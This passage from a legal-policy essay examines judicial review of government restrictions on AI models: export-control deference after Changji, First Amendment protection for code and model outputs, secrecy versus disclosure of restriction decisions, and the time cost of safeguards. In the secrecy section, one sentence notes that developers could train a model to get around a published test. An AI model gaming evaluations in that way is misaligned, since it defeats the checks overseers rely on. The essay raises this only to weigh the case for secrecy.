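Katsas (2022) explained in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* how little judicial review remains. The Commerce Department had blacklisted a textile company in China's Xinjiang region for using forced labour, and the company argued that the export law didn't permit listing on that ground. The court held that a challenger must show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, an error "so extreme that one may view it as jurisdictional or nearly so". Ordinary errors of law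 or fact aren't enough, and judges defer even more when national security is at stake. The court also doubted that such review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations.

That doubt matters for the June order. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department's letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries but restricted every foreign national, and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. In an ordinary case, a court could have struck down the order over this mismatch. Under the *Changji* standard, a judge might not consider it. The timing also makes judicial review harder, because the government lifted the controls a week after Anthropic's customer sued.

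Judge Lin could apply ordinary standards to the supply-chain designation. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* reports that the judge found Anthropic likely to succeed on all three grounds she addressed, and she ruled in the same month as the formal designation. An official who wanted to punish an AI company would therefore face much less risk in court by using an export control instead.

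*Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal government's advisory body on procedure, traces the exemption for export controls to 1949. Congress justified it then on the grounds that the controls were a temporary extension of wartime measures and were closely tied to foreign policy. ACUS found that the controls had become permanent and that the department's written reasons for refusing licences were often uninformative. It recommended repealing the exemption, sending all appeals to a single court so that it could build up expertise, and holding a prompt hearing after any suspension aimed at one exporter. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018. The case for repeal is stronger now that an export control can shut off a service people use every day.

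### Free speech and computer code

A company can still bring a constitutional claim against an export control, and encryption researchers did so in the 1990s. They argued that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it is published. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" for a court to block it.

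Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that such licensing was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It did not decide whether the compiled version, which only a machine reads, has the same protection. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs from his course online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming, but said judges should also consider what the code can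 do.

Based on these rulings, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which are billions of numbers that serve only as instructions to a machine. They think it probably also protects a model's answers, because the user is speaking through a tool and readers have a right to receive information.

Defenders of restrictions reply that running a model is conduct rather than speech. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software because of what it does, including files for making untraceable guns and programs that unlock copy-protected films. National security may also justify restrictions when speech is clearly involved. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations,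 without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

The conduct argument is stronger for an agent that breaks into a network than for a chatbot that explains history. A ban on answers about a dangerous subject targets content, so a court would probably ask whether the rule is narrow and serves a compelling interest. A ban on working attack code could pass that test. An order that withdraws a whole model is harder to call narrow because it also blocks millions of harmless answers.

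A licensing system for speech must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system for models could meet these requirements. They expect a law that made AI research secret to face much more legal difficulty. The closest precedent they cite is a 1979 case in which a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

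In the story about the critic, the chief executive's remarks on television are clearly speech, so the company wouldn't have to prove that its model's answers are too. The government may not issue an order to punish those remarks, even if it could lawfully have issued the same order for another reason.

### What to keep secret

Some secrecy is justified. Developers could train a model to get around a published test, and a public description of a bypass would help people use it. An adversary could also learn from published details which abilities officials can detect.

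Secrecy also hides favouritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases in which officials give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model while a rival with ties to the president's family releases its own. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. The think tank opposes this administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The same risks would exist under any president.

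Other developers can't learn from an unpublished decision. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the government's unpublished framework covers or who may see it. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports the complaint that most laboratory staff lack security clearances, so secret rules may exclude the people who have to follow them. Secrecy also makes regulatory capture easier, because the companies that officials consult know the standard and newcomers don't.

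Officials can avoid most of this conflict by announcing the decision and keeping only the details secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that classification should cover a record's contents but never its existence. An authority can announce that it has restricted a model, under which law, who signed the order and when it expires. It can publish a threshold such as "completes a long simulated attack in half of its attempts" and keep the test networks secret. Judges and the company's lawyers can see the rest under a protective order, as ACUS recommended in 1991 for classified evidence.

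### What each safeguard costs in speed

Requiring safeguards such as written reasons or a hearing before an emergency order can delay it dangerously. In an earlier invented example, a shutdown prevented $500 million of damage a day if the bypass was serious. In that case, spending an hour writing down reasons before the order would allow about $21 million of damage, and a week-long hearing would allow $3.5 billion. If the hearing comes after the order, the shutdown stays in force while it takes place.

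| Safeguard | How it exposes a bad order | Delay before the order | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Officials must name the ability, the evidence and the law | About an hour for one page | A fuller version within days |
| Expiry date | The order ends unless officials produce something new | None | Work on renewals; a real danger may outlast the date |
| Quick appeal | A judge can ask why comparable models remain available | None, if the order stands meanwhile | Officials and engineers spend days on the case |
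| Later publication | Outsiders can compare many orders and see who gets them | None | Editing, and some risk of helping adversaries |
| Legislative override | Politicians outside the administration can end the order | None | Weeks of debate, and probably a veto |

Surveillance law shows that fast, secret review is possible. American officials can start emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a judge's approval, but they must apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side and has refused few applications. A court for AI restrictions should therefore hear the company too, through lawyers with security clearances, and should be able to ask CAISI to run the disputed test on rival models. According to War on the Rocks, the real failure in June was the lack of any trusted, standardised process for checking the government's claim.

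Legislative override is the weakest of the five. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A president who supported the order would presumably veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers. If the order instead expires after 14 days unless a court extends it, and after 90 days unless Congress does, officials have to persuade someone outside the administration to keep it in force. Without the need for outside approval, an agency could renew a two-week order indefinitely.

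Officials could avoid these rules by making informal requests to the company, so Congress would have to require them to disclose such requests to the same court within days.
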